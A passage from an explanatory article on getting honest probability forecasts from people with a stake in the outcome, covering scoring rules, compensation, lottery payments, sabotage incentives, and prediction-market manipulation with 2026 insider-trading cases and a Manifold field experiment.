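One way around this is to pay a flat $77.25 for any forecast below 0.65, which is what an honest engineer with a belief of exactly 0.65 expects from the quadratic reward. Forecasts of 0.65 or more still earn the quadratic reward minus $4. Including the value of continuation, an engineer who believes 0.6 expects $75.75 if she reports 0.65, which is less than the flat payment, and one who believes 0.7 expects $79.00 if she reports honestly, which is more. Both therefore have reason to report on the correct side of 0.65. But because every forecast below 0.65 pays the same, the manager can't rely on the engineer to distinguish a 0.2 chance from a 0.6 chance.

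### What it costs to get a forecast

A compensation rule can make an honest report the engineer's best choice and still leave her unwilling to forecast. If approval is worth $1,000 to her and the manager deducts that amount from a reward of at most $100, she expects to pay the manager $916 when she puts the probability at 0.8.

Boutilier defines two participation conditions. Under weak participation, an honest forecaster never expects a negative payment. Under strong participation, she also never does better by staying silent, even if she thinks the manager would then make the decision she likes most.

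The manager can meet either condition by adding a fixed fee. With the quadratic reward, a bar of 0.65 and an approval worth $1,000, weak participation requires a fee of $922.75 and strong participation requires $925. With the larger fee, an honest engineer expects to be paid between about $2 and $25 when the manager approves her product. When the manager rejects it, she expects between $1,000 and $1,025, which in effect compensates her for the approval she didn't get.

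Paying to cancel out a forecaster's interest can be worth the money. In the earlier launch example, the firm breaks even on an announcement at a probability of 0.65, and engineers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the engineer values the announcement at $1,000 and the manager uses only the $100 quadratic reward, every engineer will report whatever number gets the launch announced, so the manager does best by never announcing. A compensation rule with strong participation would cost about $658 per product on average and let the firm gain $61,250. If the announcement were worth $100,000 to the engineer, the average cost would rise to about $65,000, and the manager would do better without the forecast.

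Whether the engineer accepts the rule also depends on what she expects to happen if she stays silent. If the manager never announces a date without a forecast, an engineer who puts the probability at 0.8 would accept the rule even without a fee, because she would pay $916 for something worth $1,000 to her. A firm may find it hard to charge an employee for this, though Boutilier notes that managers can sometimes require forecasts from their staff.

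The manager needs to compensate the engineer only for decisions that the manager might take. If she would never double the engineer's team, she doesn't have to pay the engineer for not doubling it. Boutilier also suggests ruling out some options in advance, when losing them would hurt the manager little but would remove much of the engineer's reason to misreport.

When several people forecast under an ordinary market scoring rule, each revises the previous forecast and pays the previous forecaster's score, so the organiser pays only for the last forecast. Boutilier finds that this saving largely disappears when the forecasters care about the decision. Even if they all have the same interest, the subsidy the organiser needs seems to grow in proportion to the number of forecasters.

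### When the manager knows the interest only roughly

The manager can't just ask the engineer how much continuation is worth to her, because she would say "nothing" if the manager deducted whatever she said. Boutilier reports preliminary results, obtained with Tuomas Sandholm, suggesting that a decision maker who always makes the best available decision generally can't get honest answers about both the probability and the expert's interests.

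She may still be able to put a limit on the engineer's interest in the decision. Suppose she knows how much each decision is worth to the engineer to within a range of width δ, measured in units of score. If she picks an estimate from each range, her errors can leave the engineer with a gain of up to 2δ from changing the decision. The limit falls to δ if she picks the same relative point in every range, such as always the middle, because some of the errors then cancel. Boutilier calls this rule uniform.

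The limit on the gain also limits how far the engineer will misreport. Under the quadratic reward, moving from a belief p to a report r costs (r − p)², so under a uniform rule a profitable misreport must satisfy

(r − p)² ≤ δ

If δ is 0.02, the forecaster's report stays within about 0.14 (√0.02) of their belief. Without uniformity, the limit is 0.2 (√0.04). Boutilier's general version replaces the squared distance with a measure of how sharply the expected-score curve bends, because a sharper bend means a larger penalty for the same misreport.

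The manager can often avoid the worst case by deducting the midpoint of the range of possible values. Suppose cancellation is worth nothing to the engineer and continuation is worth between 0.03 and 0.05. If the manager deducts 0.03 and the true value is 0.05, engineers whose beliefs are up to 0.14 below the bar of 0.65 will report 0.65. If she deducts 0.04, the deduction is off by at most 0.01 and the largest misreport is 0.10. The deduction can also be too large. If continuation is worth only 0.03 and she deducts 0.04, engineers with beliefs between 0.65 and 0.75 will report just under 0.65 to avoid the deduction.

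These misreports affect the manager's decision only near the bar, where the choice matters least to her. In the announcement example, ignoring an engineer's interest of 0.04 costs the firm an average of $20,000 per product, and ignoring an interest of 0.01 would cost $5,000. The loss is proportional to the size of the interest that remains after the manager's deduction, so any deduction between zero and twice the true value reduces it.

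Boutilier also recommends concentrating the penalties near the bar instead of making every misreport more expensive. For example, the manager could add a bet to the quadratic reward. Anyone who reports 0.65 or more would receive an extra $35 if the product ships on time and pay $65 if it is late. On average, someone who believes the probability is 0.65 would break even on the bet, but an engineer who believes it is 0.55 would lose $10. If $2 of her interest remains uncorrected, the bet reduces the largest profitable misreport from 0.14 to about 0.02. But the engineer may owe money if the product is late, which matters much more if she is risk-averse.

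### Paying in lottery tickets

A compensation rule assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to the engineer. Under the quadratic reward, a risk-averse forecaster will report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one she believes, even if she has no interest in the decision. The manager can avoid this by paying the engineer in chances of winning a fixed prize.

Suppose each point of score gives her a 1% chance of winning $50. If she reports 0.6, she has an 84% chance of the prize if the product ships and a 64% chance if it is late. Since she believes the probability of shipping is 0.6, her overall chance is 76%. Reporting 0.5 would give her a 75% chance in both cases. The only possible payments are $50 and nothing, so she does best by maximising her chance of the $50, whatever the shape of her utility function between them.

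*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gives a simple way to run the lottery. The manager calculates the forecaster's error, such as the squared distance between the report and the outcome, and draws a random number. The forecaster wins the larger of two prizes if her error is smaller than that number. If she reports 0.6 and the launch succeeds, her squared error is 0.16, so she has an 84% chance of winning the larger prize when the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The manager can use other measures of error for other kinds of forecast, such as an average number of weeks.

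In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) explain that the method assumes the forecaster treats the uncertainty about the event and the lottery that follows it as one overall chance of winning. The method doesn't require her to weigh chances in proportion to their size, as expected utility theory does. She may, for instance, treat a 76% chance as if it were 70%, as long as she always prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

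*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that paying in lottery tickets still requires the no-stakes condition. If $50 is worth half as much to the engineer after a launch as after a delay, a ticket for $50 is also worth half as much, and she will still report 0.43 when she believes 0.6.

The manager can combine tickets with a compensation rule. If continuing the project is worth as much to the engineer as an extra 4% chance of the prize, the manager deducts four points whenever the project continues. This works if the engineer values continuation equally whether or not she wins the prize.

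#### Whether people respond as the theory predicts

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well lottery payments work. Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier consensus that such payments were sound in theory but failed in practice. They suspected that the failures came from other features of earlier experiments, such as strategic games and paying people for several choices at once. In their own experiment, people forecast the colour of a ball drawn from a cage, and some were paid in lottery tickets. Paying in tickets shifted the reports in the direction expected if it reduced the effect of risk aversion. The average report from people paid in tickets also matched the researchers' estimate of what the other group believed, which they made by adjusting that group's reports for risk aversion.

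Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probability under their rule than under the ordinary quadratic reward. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, tested the same rule by asking people about events whose probability they already knew. When the experimenters explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were still wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth.

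The small penalty for misreporting may be part of the reason. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.5 lowers her chance of winning the prize by only one percentage point, and in return her chance no longer depends on the event. A manager might get better answers by telling forecasters that honesty gives them the best chance of winning and offering the formula to anyone who asks. This is more likely to help with a confused forecaster than with one who has a reason to look for a lie that would benefit her.

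### Adjusting the payment for the forecaster's utility

If the manager knows the engineer's utility function, she can keep paying in money. She calculates a proper score and pays the amount whose utility to the engineer equals that score. Liu and Saona (2026) review this approach in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* and credit it to Fang and colleagues in 2010.

Suppose the engineer has no outside stake and values a payment at its square root. Under the ordinary quadratic reward, she reports about 0.58 when she believes 0.6. The manager can correct this by squaring the score before converting it into dollars. A report of 0.6 then pays $70.56 if the product ships and $40.96 if it is late. The engineer values these payments at 8.4 and 6.4, ten times the original scores of 0.84 and 0.64, so she does best by reporting 0.6.

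If the manager guesses the engineer's utility wrong, the correction can do more harm than the original problem. If she is actually risk-neutral, squaring the score makes her best report 3p − 1 for beliefs between one third and two thirds. She would report 0.8 when she believes 0.6, which is an error of 0.2, while the manager was trying to remove an error of 0.02.

Liu and Saona show why ordinary payments require some such guess. They study forecasters with exponential utility, whose willingness to gamble a given sum doesn't depend on how rich they are. Apart from some extra freedom for reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of rule are proper however risk-averse the forecaster is. One ignores the report. The other pays a higher amount if the outcome she called more likely happens, and a lower amount if it doesn't. With the second rule, the manager would learn only which side of 0.5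 the forecaster's belief is on. Liu and Saona cite a more general 2011 result by Nicolas Lambert, that eliciting exact probabilities requires random payments when the evaluator knows little about the forecaster's attitude to risk.

The same approach can remove hedging if the manager knows the outcome weights. An engineer who values a dollar half as much if the product ships needs twice as many dollars per unit of score when it does. For a report of 0.6, the manager would pay her $1.68 if the product ships and $0.64 if it is late. The sums are kept small so that they barely affect her wealth. But if she has no stake in the outcome, this payment makes her double her odds, so she reports 0.75 when she believes the probability is 0.6.

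#### Paying for research as well as honesty

An honest forecaster may still do too little work. Suppose the engineer starts with a belief of 0.6, and a test would move it to 0.4 or 0.8 with equal chance. Under a quadratic reward of up to $100, running the test raises her expected reward from $76 to $80, so she won't run it if it costs her more than $4.

With the same limit on payments, a bet can give the engineer a much stronger reason to run the test. The manager offers her a choice between $100 if the product ships on time and nothing if it is late, or $33.33 if it ships on time and $100 if it is late. Both options are worth $60 to her if she is risk-neutral and believes the chance of shipping on time is 0.6. If she runs the test first and picks the better option given the result, her expected payment rises to $76.67, so the test is worth up to $16.67 to her.

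Liu and Saona prove that a rule of this shape, with adjusted payments, is also best for a risk-averse forecaster with exponential utility when there are two outcomes. The payments depend only on her starting belief and her risk aversion. The manager gets the forecaster's effort but a less detailed forecast, because the rule pays all reports above 0.6 alike and all reports below 0.6 alike.

### Stakes that the manager can't see

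All these adjustments to the payment fail if the manager doesn't know how the engineer's fortunes depend on the event. Karni and Safra's *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* rules out a broad class of methods in that case.

As the earlier example of the 0.43 report showed, small bets can't distinguish an engineer who thinks the probability of a launch is 0.6 and values a dollar half as much after a launch from one who thinks the probability is 0.43 and has no stake. Under exponential utility, larger bets can't either, because being richer after a launch reduces the value of every payment made then, large or small, by the same proportion.

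Some methods avoid the impossibility by assuming more about the forecaster. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) develops two kinds of procedure, both of which assume that the forecaster maximizes expected utility.

Procedures of the first kind rely on utility having an upper and a lower limit. Suppose the manager could offer a prize so large and a loss so severe that the engineer's existing wealth no longer mattered. The manager asks the engineer to choose between two gambles. One brings the prize if the product ships and the loss if it doesn't. The other brings the prize with a known probability q and the loss otherwise. Whatever her stake in the outcome, the engineer is indifferent when q equals the probability she assigns to the product shipping. However, no manager can offer such sums. The method also fails under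 exponential utility, because the harm from ever larger losses has no limit.

Procedures of the second kind estimate the person's existing wealth from her earlier choices. Suppose the manager knows that the engineer's utility is logarithmic, and asks for the most she would risk on a coin flip to win $10,000. She would risk about $9,520 if she had $200,000, and about $9,090 if she had $100,000. The manager could estimate her wealth in each outcome by asking about one flip that takes place only after a launch and another that takes place only after a delay. But doubling her wealth from $100,000 to $200,000 changes her answer by only about $430, so a little carelessness or a slightly wrong utility function could make the estimate badly wrong. If her utility were exponential, her answer would be the same at any level of wealth, and the manager could not use it to estimate her wealth at all.

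These procedures deal with differences in wealth. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design for people who value a prize differently in each outcome for other reasons, such as shame after a failed launch. Apart from this, the design assumes expected utility theory.

#### Hanson's insurance game

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed measuring how far a forecaster's information should move an agreed starting probability, instead of measuring her exact belief. This is usually enough for an evaluator, who mainly wants the information. In his proposal, the forecasters play an insurance game before they learn anything relevant. If they play it as theory predicts, they will afterwards treat lottery tickets as if a ticket were worth the same in every outcome and everyone had started from the same known probability.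 A proper score paid in tickets then leads each forecaster to report that starting probability, updated by her private information.

Suppose the agreed starting probability is 0.5, and the engineer later sees test results that are 1.5 times as likely if the product will ship as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so she reports 0.6. Without the insurance game, a stake that halved her odds to 0.75 would have led her to report 0.43.

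The method needs forecasters who update their beliefs correctly, share a starting probability that the evaluator knows, and reach an equilibrium of the game. It also has to begin before they learn anything useful. A manager could set it up when she assigns engineers to a new project, but it is too late for an engineer who has worked on the product for a year.

Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that people in weather forecasting, economics and risk analysis have successfully used much simpler scoring rules to obtain informative probabilities. This is a good reason not to give up on scoring when the theory is discouraging. But an informative forecast can still be biased towards the outcome the forecaster wants, and most weather forecasters have little at stake in whether it rains.

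### Compensating the interest, removing it or asking someone else

When an expert has an interest in the outcome, a manager can pay to cancel that interest, separate the expert from it, or find another forecaster. Boutilier shows that an expert's forecast costs the manager little when the expert wants the same decisions as she does, when the expert's interest is small compared with what the decision is worth to her, or when she can require the expert to forecast. Compensation is much better suited to an engineer who would get a $1,000 bonus when the firm announces a launch date than to one whose career depends on the project, because the manager knows the size of the bonus and the decision is worth far more than that to the firm.

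**Disclosure** means that the forecaster declares her interests. The manager needs this information to calculate a deduction or a correction, but disclosure doesn't change what the engineer gains from a high forecast. It also helps only if the audience uses it well, which the small investors studied by Malmendier and Shanthikumar failed to do. The manager should therefore decide what she will do with the answer before she asks, and she should ask about bets the engineer could still make as well as those already made.

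**Divestment** means giving up the stake, for example by selling shares in the company. This removes the financial reason to hedge and the gain from moving the share price. It works only for stakes that someone can sell, which excludes the engineer's reputation and her hopes for the product. The manager can do something similar with benefits she controls. If she promises the engineer the same number of testers whatever the forecast, the engineer no longer has a reason to inflate it to get more testers, but the manager can't use the forecast to decide where testers would be most useful.

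**Recusal** means that a neutral colleague makes the forecast instead of the interested person, who can still supply evidence. Of the three, only recusal also deals with sincere wishful thinking, provided that the interested person doesn't choose which evidence the colleague sees.

Replacing the engineer with an outsider avoids her interest but also loses her knowledge. In the announcement example, an outsider who knew only that half of products ship on time would never recommend announcing a date, so the firm would gain nothing. An engineer with an uncorrected interest of $4 would still bring the firm an average of $41,250 per product. The outsider becomes the better choice when the engineer's interest is too large to offset and cannot be removed, because she would then give the same forecast for good and bad products.

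## Forecasters and traders who can affect the event or the price

All the payments described so far are designed as if the chance that the product ships on time were fixed. An engineer who works on the product can change that chance, and a forecast score can give her a reason to lower it, even if she has no other stake in the launch.

Suppose a forecaster believes a launch has a 0.6 probability of success. If she reports 0.6, her expected reward under the quadratic rule is 0.76, out of a maximum of 1. If she makes the launch fail and reports 0, she is certain to get the maximum. When the maximum is $100, sabotage gains her $24, which is unlikely to tempt anyone who could lose her job over it. But a manager who raises the maximum to $10,000 to get more careful forecasts also raises the gain from sabotage to $2,400.

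A bonus of v for shipping reduces the temptation to sabotage the project. An honest engineer then expects 0.76 + 0.6v, while a saboteur still gets 1 and no bonus. Honesty pays better once v is more than 0.4, so an engineer who stands to gain $50 from success is safer in this respect than one with no stake. If the engineer believes the project will ship with probability p, the bonus has to exceed 1 − p, so unpromising projects need larger bonuses.

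| What she believes | Expected reward for honesty | Gain from sabotage | Bonus needed to remove the gain | Expected total with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 1.64 |

Few employees could wreck a launch outright, but one who can slightly change its chance of success gains by moving that chance closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This is because an honest forecaster's expected reward is lowest when the chance is 0.5. Raising the chance from 0.6 to 0.7 increases her expected reward from 0.76 to 0.79, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 increases the reward from 0.79 to 0.84. The score therefore rewards a little extra work on a healthy project and a little neglect of a troubled one.

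The temptation can also arise after an honest report. An engineer who has reported 0.3 will collect 0.91 if the product is late and 0.51 if it ships, so she then benefits from a delay.

### Payments that never reward a worse outcome

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to harm the principal, the person paying for the forecasts. They warn that a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage, and a market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism. A proper scoring rule avoids this if an honest forecaster's expected reward never rises as the outcome gets worse for the principal.

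The quadratic reward fails this test. An honest engineer's expected reward is 1 − p + p², which rises as p falls from 0.5 to 0. Adding a payment of 1 for success makes it 1 + p², which never rises as p falls. A smaller payment would still leave engineers tempted to lower the chance of shipping when a project is already close to failure. Like any shipping bonus, the payment gives a risk-averse engineer a reason to hedge, but an engineer with linear utility will still report honestly.

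The manager can get the same effect more cheaply by deducting 1 from the engineer's score when the product is late. An honest engineer who thinks the chance of shipping on time is 0.6 then expects to earn $36 instead of $136, but she owes the manager $36 if the product is late. If she already has a bonus of more than $100 for shipping on time, the manager doesn't need to adjust the score.

With more than two outcomes, the manager has to give up some information. Suppose an on-time launch is worth 2 to the firm, a late one 1 and a cancellation 0. A launch that is sure to be late is then worth the same on average as an even chance of an on-time launch or a cancellation. An aligned rule must pay an honest engineer the same on average in both situations. If it paid more in one, she could gain by steering the project towards it, even at a small loss to the firm. The manager can therefore use such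 a rule to learn the project's expected value, but not to give the engineer a strict incentive to report each probability honestly.

Paying many forecasters this way is also expensive. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can in the worst case cost around n times as much as one that isn't aligned. Suppose engineers forecast in a chain, where each receives her own score and pays the previous forecaster's. An engineer who lowers the forecast from 0.6 to 0.1 gains 0.35 points if the product is late and loses 0.65 if it ships, so she has a reason to delay it. To offset that incentive for the largest possible cut, from 0.6 to 0, the manager would have to promise her 1.2 points if the product ships, or $120 at $100 a point. If ten engineers all agree with the starting forecast of 0.6, the ordinary chain pays them nothing, but the aligned one pays them $1,200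 in total when the product ships.

The theorem assumes that the mechanism gives every forecaster a minimum incentive to report what she knows. Otherwise, the principal could save money by paying everyone almost nothing. Shi and colleagues state the requirement more precisely in an erratum. For any reports from the others and any constant answer a forecaster might give without thinking, there must be some belief for which honesty earns her at least a fixed amount more than that answer would. They find a similar result when it is uncertain what the principal wants or when there are limits on what the forecasters can do. A firm can keep the cost down by asking only a few of the people who can affect the launch, and by paying the ordinary score to forecasters who can't.

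### Forecasting one's own work

Managers often ask how long a job will take, and the worker who answers usually controls the pace. If the manager penalises only the forecast's squared error, a worker who forecast 15 weeks and could finish in 12 does best by dawdling until week 15.

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, show that a score gives the worker no reason to dawdle only if it never rises with the completion time, whatever she has forecast. For jobs that take less than 20 weeks, one rule from the family they describe is

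score = 2fx − f² − 40x

where f is the forecast and x the actual time, both in weeks. The manager can add a constant to make the payments positive. The worker's best forecast is still the time she expects to take. After forecasting 15 weeks, she scores −375 by finishing in 15 and −345 by finishing in 12, so she has no reason to wait.

The worker and her manager might also collude. Suppose the firm scores the manager on accuracy and the worker by 2f − x, where f is the forecast and x is the completion time in weeks, so that she scores higher by finishing sooner. If a job should take ten weeks, an honest forecast earns her 10 when she finishes on time. If the two agree to forecast 18 weeks and she takes 18, she earns 18 and the manager's forecast is perfect. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues give both proper scores and require that the sum of the scores never rise as the completion time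 increases.

These rules keep the forecast score from giving the worker a reason to slack, but they don't give her a reason to work hard. Bacon and colleagues assume that she has no other reason to slack, perhaps because of her salary and prospects of promotion.

### Three motives in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Observers read the price as a probability, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. An informed trader with no other interest buys when she thinks the event is more likely than the price suggests and sells when she thinks it is less likely, which brings her information into the price. Other traders may have different motives.

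| Motive | What the trader gains | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the event, or the official reading that settles the contract | The contract pays out | Moves it towards an outcome that she then brings about |
| Hedging | The contract pays when she is otherwise worse off | Moves it away from the outcome she hopes for |
| Influencing other people | She benefits from what they do after seeing the price | Moves it towards the number that suits her |

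An engineer who buys contracts that pay if the launch is late may be insuring herself against a delay, or she may stand to gain from one. Suppose she will receive a $5,000 bonus if the product launches on time, and each contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. She has spent the purchase price either way, so it doesn't affect which outcome she prefers. If she holds 3,000 contracts, she will receive $5,000 after an on-time launch and $3,000 after a delay, so she still wants the launch and the contracts are insurance. If she holds 8,000, she will receive $8,000 after a delay, so she is better off if the launch is late.

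The quadratic reward limits what she can gain from sabotage, but in a market she can keep buying as long as someone will sell to her. A bonus large enough to deter sabotage under a small forecast reward may therefore be far too small in a busy market.

Sabotage is easiest when one person can decide the outcome alone. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade on an outcome and then vote to decide it. The model allows for voters who don't trade, as in an election market, where many voters never place a bet.

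### Traders accused of controlling the outcome

In April 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded an unusual spike in temperature, and a trader on the prediction market Polymarket made money betting on it. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that the trader won around $34,000 and that the market had given the airport less than a 1% chance of exceeding the temperature specified in the bet. French police are investigating possible tampering, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

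The contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual volume for a daily Paris temperature contract that month (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Météo-France, the national weather service, sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police. WMOT (2026) adds that the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People on internet forums guessed that someone used a hairdryer, but these reports do not establish what caused the spike or who was responsible.

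If someone did heat the sensor, the market's original price may have been a good forecast of the weather. The contract paid according to the sensor's reading, so the bets gave people a reason to tamper with the sensor. Anyone who later checked the market's record would see that an event priced at 1% had happened, and might wrongly conclude that the traders had been overconfident.

CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that Kalshi, another large prediction market, suspended three American political candidates after establishing that they had traded on elections in which they were directly involved. Two had placed trades worth less than $100, and they accepted fines and five-year bans. The third made several trades tied to his campaign, some before he formally announced he was running. Candidates decide for themselves whether to run,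 and they can usually ensure a loss by withdrawing, though they can't guarantee a win.

#### Inside information

The largest cases involve traders accused of using secret information. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant who helped plan and carry out the capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he used what he knew to bet about $33,000 on related outcomes and made about $410,000. They do not accuse him of changing the operation to win his bets.

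The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, sued him on the same day. Mondaq's *Client Alert* quotes its enforcement director as saying that this was the agency's first insider-trading charge involving event contracts. Prosecutors and the CFTC believe that existing laws against fraud, insider trading and manipulation cover prediction markets, but the *Client Alert* warns that the law is not settled.

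A month later, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential data to bet on which names would top the company's list of popular searches. They allege that he made about $1.2 million. SAN's *Google employee's arrest raises questions about insider trading on prediction markets* describes bets on at least 23 contracts but does not suggest that he could change the list. A trader who only has inside information may break the law and cheat other traders, but his bets push the price towards the truth, whereas a trader who controls the outcome can change it so that a good price turns out to be wrong.

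Prosecutors may find it harder to charge people who only control an outcome. Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* argues that every charge against the soldier rests on his duty to keep the information secret. Polymarket also took bets on whether an online influencer would announce that he and a partner were expecting a baby. Those grounds wouldn't apply to him, because he decides when to announce it and owes nobody secrecy. The complaint in Paris also rests on more than control of the outcome, because it alleges interference with a data system, which would be an offence even if nobody had bet.

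Prediction markets have increased their own policing. After the soldier's arrest, Polymarket hired the analytics firm Chainalysis to help track trades, and by August it had sent dozens of its traders' cases to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes the platforms' efforts as a race to curb insider trading. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*). A referral or review is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a charge, which itself doesn't establish guilt.

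It is also unclear how much the platforms can detect. Polymarket says it flagged the soldier's trades itself, but Popular Information points out that the indictment credits reports in the press and on social media. The soldier allegedly opened a new account and immediately placed large bets on one subject, but someone who spread small bets over several established accounts would have been much harder to find.

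### What it costs to move a price

A trader can try to influence a decision by moving the market price, even without any power over the event. Politicians have long bet on themselves to make their campaigns look stronger. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) notes that standard prediction markets combine people's beliefs without modelling the decision that follows, so their rules don't address traders who care about that decision.

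Suppose a firm runs an internal market on the launch, and the manager will continue the project if the price is at least 0.65. The price is 0.60, which is also the true probability. Many such markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. One common kind keeps a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts and sets prices so that the product of the two stocks stays constant. If the market maker started with 1,000 of each, an engineer would need to spend about $138 on 221 "yes" contracts to raise the price from 0.60 to 0.65.

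On average she gets back about $132 of that money (221 × 0.60), so she expects to lose only about $5.60. Lifting the price to 0.70 would raise that loss to about $24. As with the quadratic reward, doubling the distortion roughly quadruples its cost. If the engineer values continuation at $1,000, the price will not stay below 0.65 unless someone else pushes it back down.

Other traders have little reason to correct the price here. A trader who knows that the true probability is 0.60 can buy "no" contracts until the price returns to that level, but he expects to earn only the $5.60 that the engineer loses. He won't bother if he has to spend an afternoon studying the project to find out that the price is wrong.

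### When a manipulator improves the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that attempts at manipulation can make prices more accurate. They start with a standard model of a market with informed traders and add a trader who wants the price to be close to a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price.

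The unpredictable part of the target can even help. It pushes the price away from its proper value, which lets informed traders profit, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed. Suppose studying the launch costs a trader $100. If the price is usually wrong by 2 cents, he has to buy 5,000 contracts to cover that cost. If manipulators often push it 15 cents off, he needs only 667. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* goes further, saying that a real-money market open to almost anyone should become more accurate as more wealthy interests want to manipulate it.

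In a laboratory test reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked observers with no information of their own to forecast an asset's value from its market price. The prices improved their forecasts. The researchers then gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. Those traders tried to move the price, but the experiment did not show that they made the observers' forecasts less accurate.

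The argument depends on several conditions that a small internal market may not meet.

- **Correcting the price has to pay.** The $5.60 in the example is too little to attract anyone. A market with regular manipulation and plenty of trading offers more.
- **The other traders need enough money.** In a laboratory experiment described in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter found that determined manipulators with ample funds could stop prices from conveying information and mislead people who relied on them.
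- **Somebody other than the manipulator must be able to learn the truth.** If only the engineer has seen the test results, outsiders can't easily tell whether she is buying because of good news or because she wants the project to continue.
- **The manipulator must not control the event.** Traders who correctly judged the launch to have a 0.6 chance will lose money to someone who can make it fail, and they may stop trading once they suspect this.

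Yiling Chen and colleagues studied the third condition in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011). In their model, one trader has private information and benefits from a high price, and a second trader trades after her. If everyone knows that she benefits, the final price can often still reflect all the traders' information. When she has good news, she proves it by making a trade so costly that she wouldn't have made it with bad news. But if the second trader is unsure whether she benefits from a high price, and the benefit could be large, he can't interpret her trades and some of the information is lost.

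Uncertainty about the manipulator helps in Hanson and Oprea's model but hurts in Chen's because different people hold the information. Uncertainty about a manipulator's aims creates profits for independent traders who can study the event themselves, but it makes the manipulator's own knowledge harder to use. An engineer trading on her own product is closer to Chen's case.

A trader may also accept a loss in one market to profit in another. Boutilier cites work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami on experts who misreport in one market to change prices elsewhere. Suppose traders in a larger market on the firm's annual sales watch the launch market. The engineer takes an expected loss of $5.60 to push the launch price up by 5 cents, and the sales price rises by 3 cents in response. If she can then sell 1,000 sales contracts at the higher price, she gains $30. To someone who saw only her trades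 in the launch market, she would look careless.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether traders undo manipulation. They placed bets on Manifold, a website where users trade in a play currency that, at the time, they could convert into charitable donations. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets, pushed it down by 5 in another third, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups must come from the bets or from luck.

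| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0 |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The gap after 60 days had a standard error of 1.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. Earlier reviewers had concluded that manipulation affects prices only briefly. In a 1998 experiment, Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and saw their effect on the odds disappear within about 20 minutes, but he had cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes.

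The gap shrank faster in markets with more traders. After a week, it had shrunk by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. It shrank by 47% where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% where it didn't, although this difference is only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi expected both patterns, because more traders have more money to undo a bet, and a forecast from elsewhere gives traders less reason to treat the price as evidence.

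Their simulations show why prices may not fully return to their earlier level. They start with 11 traders who have different beliefs, then push the price from 0.50 to 0.55. Traders who think the new price is too high bet against it, but they are risk-averse and have limited money, so they undo only about 40% of the push. If traders adopt the market price as their own belief, they undo none of the push.

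These markets were small. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, and the average one had 27 traders. They repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank again, but the raised prices were still above the lowered ones on all six days of the comparison.

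Nobody has run such an experiment on the largest real-money markets. Having more traders there would tend to undo a push to the price, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of the same size would last longer, because it costs more to reverse and may look more like an informed trader's bet. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that their results understate the danger of manipulation, since they made only one bet in each market and a real manipulator could keep buying.

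### Before relying on a price

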